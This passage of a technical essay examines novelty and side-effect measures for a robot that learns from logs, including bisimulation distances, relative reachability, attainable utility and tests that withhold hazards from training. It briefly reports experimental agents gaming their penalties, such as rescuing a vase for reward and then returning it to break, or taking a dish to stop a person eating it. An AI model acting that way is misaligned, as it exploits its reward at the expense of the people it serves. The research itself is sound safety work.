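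A single combined reward can also hide a harm that a gain offsets. Suppose a hallway has a shortcut that gives a reward of 3 but breaks a vase, at a cost of 1. The total is 2, as in the logged hallway, so the distance between the two hallways is 0. The designer can prevent this by keeping the cost separate and giving it its own distance $d_k$, the bisimulation metric with costs in place of rewards.

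The reward distance and the cost distance can have different thresholds. In this hallway both distances are 1, so with thresholds of 5 for reward and 0.5 for cost, only the cost distance flags the vase. By the same proof as for rewards, $d_k$ bounds the difference in the lowest total cost that the robot could reach. Researchers have begun to connect bisimulation metrics with safety constraints, and Tao and colleagues cite a paper on using them for safe reinforcement learning.

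Penalties and separate constraints both require someone to specify the vase as something to avoid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that constraints work well if the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

### Distances over many rewards

A designer who can't name the hazard can compare states under many rewards at once. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an embedding in which each coordinate is the best value of the state under a different reward function. The average gap between two such embeddings is the attainable utility measure, which Krakovna and colleagues write as

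$$d_{AU}(s,s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} |V_r(s) - V_r(s')|$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards and $V_r$ the best value under reward $r$. The rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ can be random.

Ignoring discounting, suppose each random reward gives $w$, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, if an intact vase is in the hallway at the end. With a vase in the hallway, the robot can keep it when $w$ is positive and break it when $w$ is negative, so the best value is the larger of $w$ and 0. In the logged hallway, which has no vase, the value is always 0. The average gap is ¼, so the two hallways are no longer at distance 0.

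But random rewards can also depend on paint. If a reward gives a random amount between −1 and 1 for standing between blue walls, the average gap for the repainted hallway is ½, twice the average for the vase, so the false alarm about paint returns and ranks above the hazard.

Choosing only rewards that fit the log doesn't separate the vase from the blue walls either. The log contains neither, so it fits a reward that penalizes one as well as it fits a reward that penalizes the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests making an agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to do harm than good. That makes the agent cautious about both changes, but it isn't enough by itself to identify which one matters.

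Removing the reward altogether is not a solution. Toso and colleagues removed it to make a model reusable across tasks, but they concede that the reward term is crucial when someone uses the metric to transfer policies or approximate values. This caveat applies to a robot that copies its behaviour from the nearest logged state, because it is transferring a policy.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

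Research on side effects avoids the paint problem by comparing the state after an action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, instead of comparing two different hallways. The walls are blue in both states, so paint adds nothing to the distance. The vase is broken after the shortcut but whole after waiting, so the gap under the random rewards above is still ¼.

Krakovna and colleagues define a second measure of this kind, relative reachability. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it cannot (in a version without discounting or chance). If the action leads to $s$ and doing nothing leads to $s'$, the measure is

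$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

which is the share of all states that the action has put out of reach. Suppose the robot can walk anywhere and break vases but not mend them. With one vase, breaking it rules out the half of all states in which the vase is whole, so the measure is 0.5.

Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could get back to its starting point, so breaking one vase was as bad as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for two. The penalty for $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$, which soon levels off, so the tenth vase adds only about 0.001. A permanent scuff mark also gets the same 0.5 penalty as a broken vase, unless someone weights the states by importance. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback.

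They tested these measures as penalties subtracted from an agent's reward in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could push a box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path and push the box somewhere it could be retrieved. When the penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back, the agent pushed the box into the corner. When the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the longer path.

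The choice of baseline mattered as much. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with these two penalties took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because the meal would be an irreversible change. Novelty scores also compare the present with a fixed record, so they too react to changes that other people make on purpose. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, several agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt, where it would break. A baseline in which the agent did nothing for only the latest step, with later effects included, avoided both errors.

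Two later results suggest that the rewards don't need to be chosen as carefully as it seems. In the 2022 work, agents that preserved their ability to pursue random rewards avoided side effects that nobody had specified. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random reward was enough for an agent to finish its task and avoid many side effects in larger environments.

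An agent that asks for help could apply the same measure before acting, using stopping to ask as the baseline. If the shortcut would put many states out of reach, the robot asks. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar earlier method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, in which the agent has permission to change some features of the world and asks a supervisor about changing others. The method needs a list of labelled features, which a camera does not provide.

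This works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. An agent whose driving is compared with that crash would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The agents in their experiments also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and exact relative reachability takes too much computation to use beyond grid worlds.

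Bastankhah and colleagues study agents that learn many distinguishable ways of affecting the world, and show that one of the resulting embeddings groups states by what the agent can bring about from them. Their theory merges two maze positions that differ only in wall colour, but gives no reason to merge a hallway with a vase and one without, since only the first allows the outcome "broken vase". However, it also merges states that offer the same outcomes under swapped action names, so like the lax bisimulation metric it raises no alarm in the mirrored hallway. It also does not address hazards that the robot cannot influence.

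### Reading preferences from the surroundings

If people have lived in a building for years and the vase is still whole, they have probably been walking around it, which is some evidence that they care about it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses this kind of evidence to infer preferences that the stated reward omits. The method searches for preferences that would explain the state in which the robot finds the room.

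This method can also infer that people want something changed. In one test, the agent had to put batteries into a toy train to keep it running. The penalties for side effects counted this as damage, and agents with those penalties failed the harder version of the task, in which the stated reward did not mention the train. But the method cannot infer that people care about a vase far from where they walk. Someone in a hurry would not have broken it anyway, so finding it intact is no evidence that people value it, and the robot in the experiment broke it. The method's penalty for breaking a vase is therefore most reliable in the places people use most.

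### Running a generic detector alongside

The remaining option is to add a second, generic score and raise an alarm if either score is too high. In the hallway, any threshold on Euclidean distance low enough to flag the vase also flags the paint.

Using both scores leaves fewer requests for each. The robot makes 20,000 decisions a day, and its staff can answer 20 requests. If the two scores share those requests equally, each may raise false alarms on only 0.05% of decisions, so both thresholds have to rise and both scores miss more of the states they should flag. After someone repaints the building, the staff can reduce the generic score's false alarms by approving states, because the robot adds approved states to its log and scores them 0 on later visits. But a person who approves a hallway because the paint is harmless also approves the vase standing in it, unless the robot also stores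 the path the person chose.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a spinning fan, which a generic distance could treat as a constant environment or as one that is always changing, depending on the representation and metric.

Requiring the generic score to agree with a check on side effects reduces false alarms. The robot would ask when either the task-relevant distance is high, or the state is generically new and the planned action would put many states out of reach. The repainted hallway is new, but walking through it changes nothing, so the robot continues. It also continues when it would scuff a familiar hallway, because the scuff is irreversible but the state is not new. At the vase both conditions hold, so it asks. It also asks at the hole and the forklift, where the task-relevant distance is high. This rule gives the right answer in all four of the original hallways,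 but none of the works described here tested it. It also assumes that the robot can predict that the vase will break, which it may not have learned from a log without vases.

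## Learning the distance from the data that it must judge

Learning a distance from a log without holes has the same problem as learning from a log without vases to predict that a vase will break. To place the hole 12 from the logged hallway, the robot would have to know that the shortcut gives −10 there, which it cannot learn from the log. If it knew that, it would take the main path and would not need an alarm.

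Learning the distance from the robot's log makes the method circular. The robot most needs a novelty score in states far from the log, where the log provides the least evidence about rewards, next states and embeddings. The exact metric is well defined in those states, but a network trained on the log can only extrapolate to them.

### Four gaps in the log

Training may never have adjusted the encoder for the new input. For example, an encoder might multiply each of the hallway's four features by a weight and add up the results. Training changes the weight on the hole feature in proportion to that feature, which is 0 in every logged state, so the weight keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.3, the hole is at distance 0.3, which is unrelated to −10. Many designers also shrink all weights slightly at every step to prevent overfitting. At 0.01% per step, the weight falls to less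 than a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 100,000 steps, and the encoder maps the hole to nearly the same point as the familiar floor. A deep network is harder to analyse, but it can also map a new object onto a familiar one.

The log may also include a state but not what happened after it. The robot may have recorded a door and then stopped, so the log has a picture of the door but no transition from it. The distance between two such doors is then whatever the network outputs, because no recorded transition constrains it.

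Even a log that includes the next states can lack the rewards that matter. Suppose a forklift hits the robot on 3% of its trips past a loading bay. A log with 20 trips has a 54% chance of containing no collision, and a distance learned from such a log has no basis for separating the bay from a quiet corridor. Careful operators make this gap more likely by keeping the robot away from places where they expect accidents. If the log contains no differences in reward, every distance collapses to zero. In tests from 2026, Bastankhah and colleagues found that bisimulation embeddings mainly captured the features on which the reward depended. The embeddings were also sensitive to noise that was correlated over time, which they trace mainly to the learned model of transitions. A learned distance can therefore ignore a hazard that never reduced the reward in the log and still respond to a slowly changing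 light.

Finally, the designer may set the threshold on the data that trained the encoder, which causes extra alarms because training has already fitted those distances. Setting it on whole held-out episodes avoids these alarms, but those episodes contain no holes either. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the errors of a learned transition model and claims a guaranteed detection rate. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the ranking of scores on calibration cases, and in general its guarantees cover only new cases from the same source as the calibration cases. A designer who calibrates on ordinary episodes can therefore control the false alarm rate, but learns nothing about how often the score will miss a hole.

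### Zero training error with the wrong distance

Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that missing transitions can make a learned distance wrong without any sign of it during training. Their result concerns distances of the MICo type. Let $x$ be a pair of states and $x'$ the pair that follows it, let $U$ be the exact distance and $\hat U$ the learned one. Training can measure the residual $\epsilon$, the gap between $\hat U$ and its target. The designer cares about the error $\Delta = \hat U - U$. Subtracting the equation for $U$ from the definition of the residual gives

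$$\Delta(x) = \epsilon(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon(x_0) + \gamma\,\epsilon(x_1) + \gamma^2\,\epsilon(x_2) + \dots\big]$$

where $x_0 = x$ and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the pairs that follow. The error is the discounted sum of all residuals along the two futures. If the residual is zero for every pair that the policy can reach, the error is zero too. But training only reduces residuals for pairs in the log. If the two futures leave the log, the sum includes residuals that nobody measures, and these can take any value. Proposition 4 of the paper therefore states that a distance can have zero residual on the whole log and still be wrong by some constant $C$ on a logged pair.

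In their example, the log contains one transition from each of two states, both with reward 0, and nothing after them. If the distance is set to $C/\gamma$ between the two next states and to $C$ between the two logged states, the target is $0 + \gamma \times C/\gamma = C$, so the residual is zero. But if no later transition earns a reward, the true distance between the logged states is 0, and the error is $C$. With $C = 9$ and a discount of 0.9, the next states are assigned a distance of 10, and a robot that asks for help above a distance of 5 would do so in a state that is equivalent to a familiar one.

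Because of the same gap, a learned distance can miss a hazard. Suppose the two logged states again give rewards of 0, but one leads to a state that earns 0 and the other to a state that earns −10, and the log ends before either reward. The next states are 10 apart, so the logged states are 9 apart. A network that puts both distances at 0 has a target of $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$ and fits the log perfectly. Any other pair of distances fits equally well if the distance between the logged states is 0.9 times the distance between the next states, so the log can't identify the true pair.

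The solution that training finds depends on the network's initial weights and on how it generalises. Suppose both distances start at 2. The target for the logged pair is then 1.8, so training reduces its distance. If each update changes the distance between the next states by the same amount, because the network treats the two pairs alike, both distances fall to 0. If the updates don't change the distance between the next states, the logged distance stops at 1.8. In both cases the residual ends at zero and the logged distance is far below 9.

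This argument adapts one about value functions. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that with a single recorded transition, a value function can have zero residual and an arbitrarily large error, and that it can also have a large residual and no error. The same holds for learned distances. If the network gives the correct distance of 9 for the logged pair, which is the distance the designer wants, but gives 0 for the next states, the residual is 9.

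In a log of complete runs, the problem is smaller than the proposition suggests, because the next state of almost every transition is the starting state of another. Gaps remain at the ends of runs and wherever chance or a different action could have led elsewhere. Errors also shrink as they pass backwards through the log. For two runs that end together, with a discount of 0.9, an error of 10 at the end becomes 9 one step earlier, 3.5 ten steps earlier and less than 0.1 after 44 steps. With a discount of 0.99, it takes 459 steps to fall that far. The worst case is a run that is cut short for a reason, such as when an operator stops the robot just before an accident, which removes the one reward that would have separated those last states from safe ones.

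Zang and colleagues also measured the two quantities for a simulated robot. On sets of 100 to 2,000 transitions, the average squared residual was about 0.001 to 0.003 and the average squared error was 0.28 to 0.29. They could not compute the true distance, so they used the difference in value between the two states, which they take to be equal to it when transitions are deterministic. But the true distance can be larger, as with the two equally good paths that were 2 apart under the on-policy metric, so part of the measured error may come from using the difference in value instead.

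### Expectile targets and reward scaling

Ordinary training moves a distance towards the average of its targets. Zang and colleagues replace this with expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If $e$ is the target minus the current distance, the loss is

$$\tau\,\max(e,0)^2 + (1-\tau)\,\max(-e,0)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ this is the usual squared loss up to a constant factor, and larger values increase the distance. For the hallway with a forklift behind its doors 30% of the time, training with the squared loss gives a distance of 2.7 from an ordinary hallway. Their code applies the loss to sampled targets, so $\tau = 0.7$ would give 4.5 and $\tau = 0.9$ about 7.1.

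This helps a novelty score because a rare hazard in the log is no longer averaged away. Zang and colleagues also prove that raising $\tau$ never lowers the exact distance. When $\tau$ is at least 0.5, the exact distance therefore still bounds the difference in value under the policy that produced the log.

The expectile loss does not rule out the dangerous example, however. There the learned distance equals its target, so $e$ and the loss are both 0 for every $\tau$. Zang and colleagues argue that their method avoids the failure implicitly. They prove that in deterministic environments, as $\tau$ approaches 1, the distance approaches the largest one that the logged actions support. But the loss can only give more weight to hazards in the log. It can't account for missing ones, because the target in their algorithm still includes the network's own distance between the next states, even when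 the log has no transition from them.

Their other remedy scales the rewards to suit SimSR's bounded cosine distance, by mapping them to between 0 and 1 and multiplying the reward difference by $1-\gamma$. Without this, SimSR almost failed on all 12 logs with numerical inputs. With it, SimSR roughly matched the same policy learner without a pretrained encoder, and adding the expectile loss improved it further. The rescaling harmed MICo, whose distance is unbounded. At this scale, their bound on the error in value divides the error in the distance by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so at a discount of 0.99 a distance error of 0.01 allows a value error of 100, the largest possible with these rewards.

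Zang and colleagues ran the tests with camera images on eight logs of simulated running and walking robots. They trained each encoder on a log, froze it, and trained a policy on its embeddings. The table shows the total return over the eight logs, with each log's return averaged over three runs.

| Training of the encoder | Total return |
|---|---|
| MICo | 2,715 |
| MICo with expectile loss | 3,253 |
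| SimSR | 3,507 |
| SimSR with expectile loss and reward scaling | 4,043 |
| Guessing the action from successive states | 3,114 |
| Best of three contrastive methods | 3,571 |

Half of MICo's gain came from a single log, where its return rose from 177 to 449, and the improved version still scored below two of the contrastive methods. The improved SimSR was the best overall. The individual scores for the two improved methods add up to 3,247 and 4,099 instead of the printed totals, but this doesn't change the ranking.

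These results show that the embeddings became more useful for learning a policy, but they are weak evidence that distances between embeddings indicate novelty. The policy learner passed the embeddings through further trained layers and never used the distance between two states, so it could do well even if the distances were wrong. As in the PLOFF experiments, the policies also ran in the environments that produced the logs, so an encoder that gave every hole the same embedding as the floor would have performed just as well.

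### Bringing in information from outside the log

One reply to the circularity argument is that every novelty score makes assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Mittag and colleagues list the main weakness of each detector in their benchmark. Distance to the average, for example, assumes that familiar data form a roughly elliptical cloud, and reconstruction error assumes that a network reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly, although it sometimes reproduces them well. Which assumption works depends on the fault. Detectors based on how common a state is miss delayed observations, because every delayed state is familiar. Euclidean distance assumes that all coordinates matter in proportion to their size, an assumption that failed in the hallway.

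Circularity does seem to be a matter of degree, as this view holds, but a learned distance has a weakness that Euclidean distance lacks. Euclidean distance always puts the hole 1 away from the logged state, and the designer can check this before the robot moves. With a learned distance, the log determines which features count, so a network trained on a log without holes can learn to ignore them. The designer therefore needs to know how far the network can be trusted beyond its data.

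Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, studied this for learned values. In simple tasks on a line, networks were accurate between logged points and near the edges of the data, but poor farther out. For very wide networks, whose training is nearly linear, they prove a limit on how much the learned value at a new point can differ from the learned value at the nearest logged point. The limit shrinks as the points get closer, but it applies to the network's output, not to the true value. At the hole, the network may repeat the 2 it learned for the shortcut in the logged hallway, which is within the limit but wrong by 12.

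Smoothness alone therefore does not help an alarm, because a smooth encoder tends to keep a slightly altered state close to the original. An alarm also needs a lower limit on distances, to stop the encoder from merging different inputs. Suppose we require distances between embeddings to be at least half the raw distances. The hole is then at least 0.5 from the logged hallway. But the repainted walls are at least 5 away, so any threshold low enough for this constraint alone to guarantee that the hole is flagged also flags the paint. The constraint brings back part of the Euclidean ranking that the learned distance was meant to replace.

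Data from other sources can supply what the log lacks. Logs from other buildings may contain falls and collisions, and a simulator can produce thousands of them without damage, provided that its designers included holes. Recordings without rewards are easier to collect, and methods that drop the reward term, such as that of Toso and colleagues, can learn from them. These recordings supply missing next states but not missing penalties, so in the dangerous example they would show where each state leads but not that one of the places carries a penalty of 10.

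Known symmetries provide extra data with little effort. If the designer knows that a mirrored hallway works like the original with left and right swapped, each recorded transition also yields its mirror image. Recolouring the images likewise trains the network to ignore colour, though this did harm in the jumping game where red and green obstacles called for different actions. Symmetries extend the logged data to new places, but they can't add a kind of hazard that the log doesn't contain.

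The designer can also build a guess into the distance. Liang and colleagues do this by setting a minimum uncertainty for their predicted rewards, but the network does not learn that minimum from the data.

The robot also learns from its requests for help, but only about states that it flags as unfamiliar. When it treats the hole as familiar, it doesn't ask, so nobody corrects the distance until the robot falls in.

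### Withholding a hazard to test the score

A designer can measure how much the score depends on having seen a hazard by removing one from the log. The log, or a simulator, must contain some examples of the hazard to begin with. For holes, the test goes as follows:

1. Remove every transition that starts or ends at a hole, along with the rest of any run that passes through one. If a hole remains in the log as a next state, the encoder still trains on its image.
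2. Retrain the encoder and any models of rewards and transitions from scratch, with several random starting points.
3. Set the threshold on ordinary episodes that took no part in training.
4. Score the removed holes, and also some harmless changes that the training log lacks, such as new paint.
5. Repeat the scoring with a network trained on the full log, with an untrained network of the same design, and with Euclidean distance. Leave the holes out of the set of neighbours each time, since otherwise every hole is at distance 0 from itself.

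The comparisons help to locate a failure:

| Trained with holes | Trained without holes | Untrained network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags them | flags them | misses them | the rest of the log taught the network enough |
| flags them | misses them | misses them | the distance works only for hazards in the log |
| flags them | misses them | flags them | training taught the network to ignore holes |
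| flags them | flags them | flags them | the inputs differ enough without any training |
| misses them | misses them | either | the distance leaves holes out, or training failed |

The untrained network is an important control because a network can pass some checks without learning anything. Dadashi and colleagues showed that their learned distance between a logged state and a noisy copy of it grew as they added more noise. An untrained network would probably show the same pattern, since larger changes to its input usually cause larger changes to its output. The harmless changes are also an important control, because a score that flags every new coat of paint as well as every hole has not learned to tell them apart.

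Earlier experiments show how to cut regions out of a log, although they measured agents' performance, not whether a score flagged the missing states. Li and colleagues removed two small areas on the route to the goal from the log of a simulated ant in a maze. Three leading methods for learning from logs then did badly, even though the remaining data passed close by. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) removed everything within 2.5 units of the goal in such a maze, slightly more than one grid cell. In a second maze it also removed two areas away from the goal. The same arrangement can be used to test whether an alarm treats a missing region that matters to the reward differently from one that doesn't.

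A graded version of this test can show how quickly the score becomes unreliable as mazes differ more from the training mazes. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) tested agents on mazes that were absent from training and grouped them by the number of changes separating each one from the nearest training maze. It also spread a fixed total of one million transitions over 5, 10, 20 or 40 training mazes. The same split can show whether a more varied log improves detection when the amount of data stays the same.

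These tests still need a way to tell a false alarm from a correct one. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes artificial tasks in which the best action is known in every state. Training states lie inside a cube, and test states come from inside it and from a series of larger cubes around it. The designer knows which states are unfamiliar and how far the agent's action is from the best one, so an alarm counts as false if the agent would have acted well anyway. But a point outside the cube has the same features as the training states, only with more extreme values, which is an easier kind of novelty than an object the robot has never seen.

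The number of separate hazards matters more than the number of images, because a hundred frames of one hole are close to a single observation. If a score flags 18 of 20 separate holes, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Even if it flags 30 of 30, it could still miss nearly 10% of holes.

The designer should repeat the test with other hazards, withholding forklifts in one round and spilled liquid in the next. A score that flags each hazard without having trained on it deserves some trust with the next unknown one, although the test covers only hazards the designer already thought of. If the designer adjusts the encoder until it flags the withheld holes, the holes no longer show how it handles hazards that played no part in its design. At least one kind of hazard should therefore stay out of every round until the design is final.
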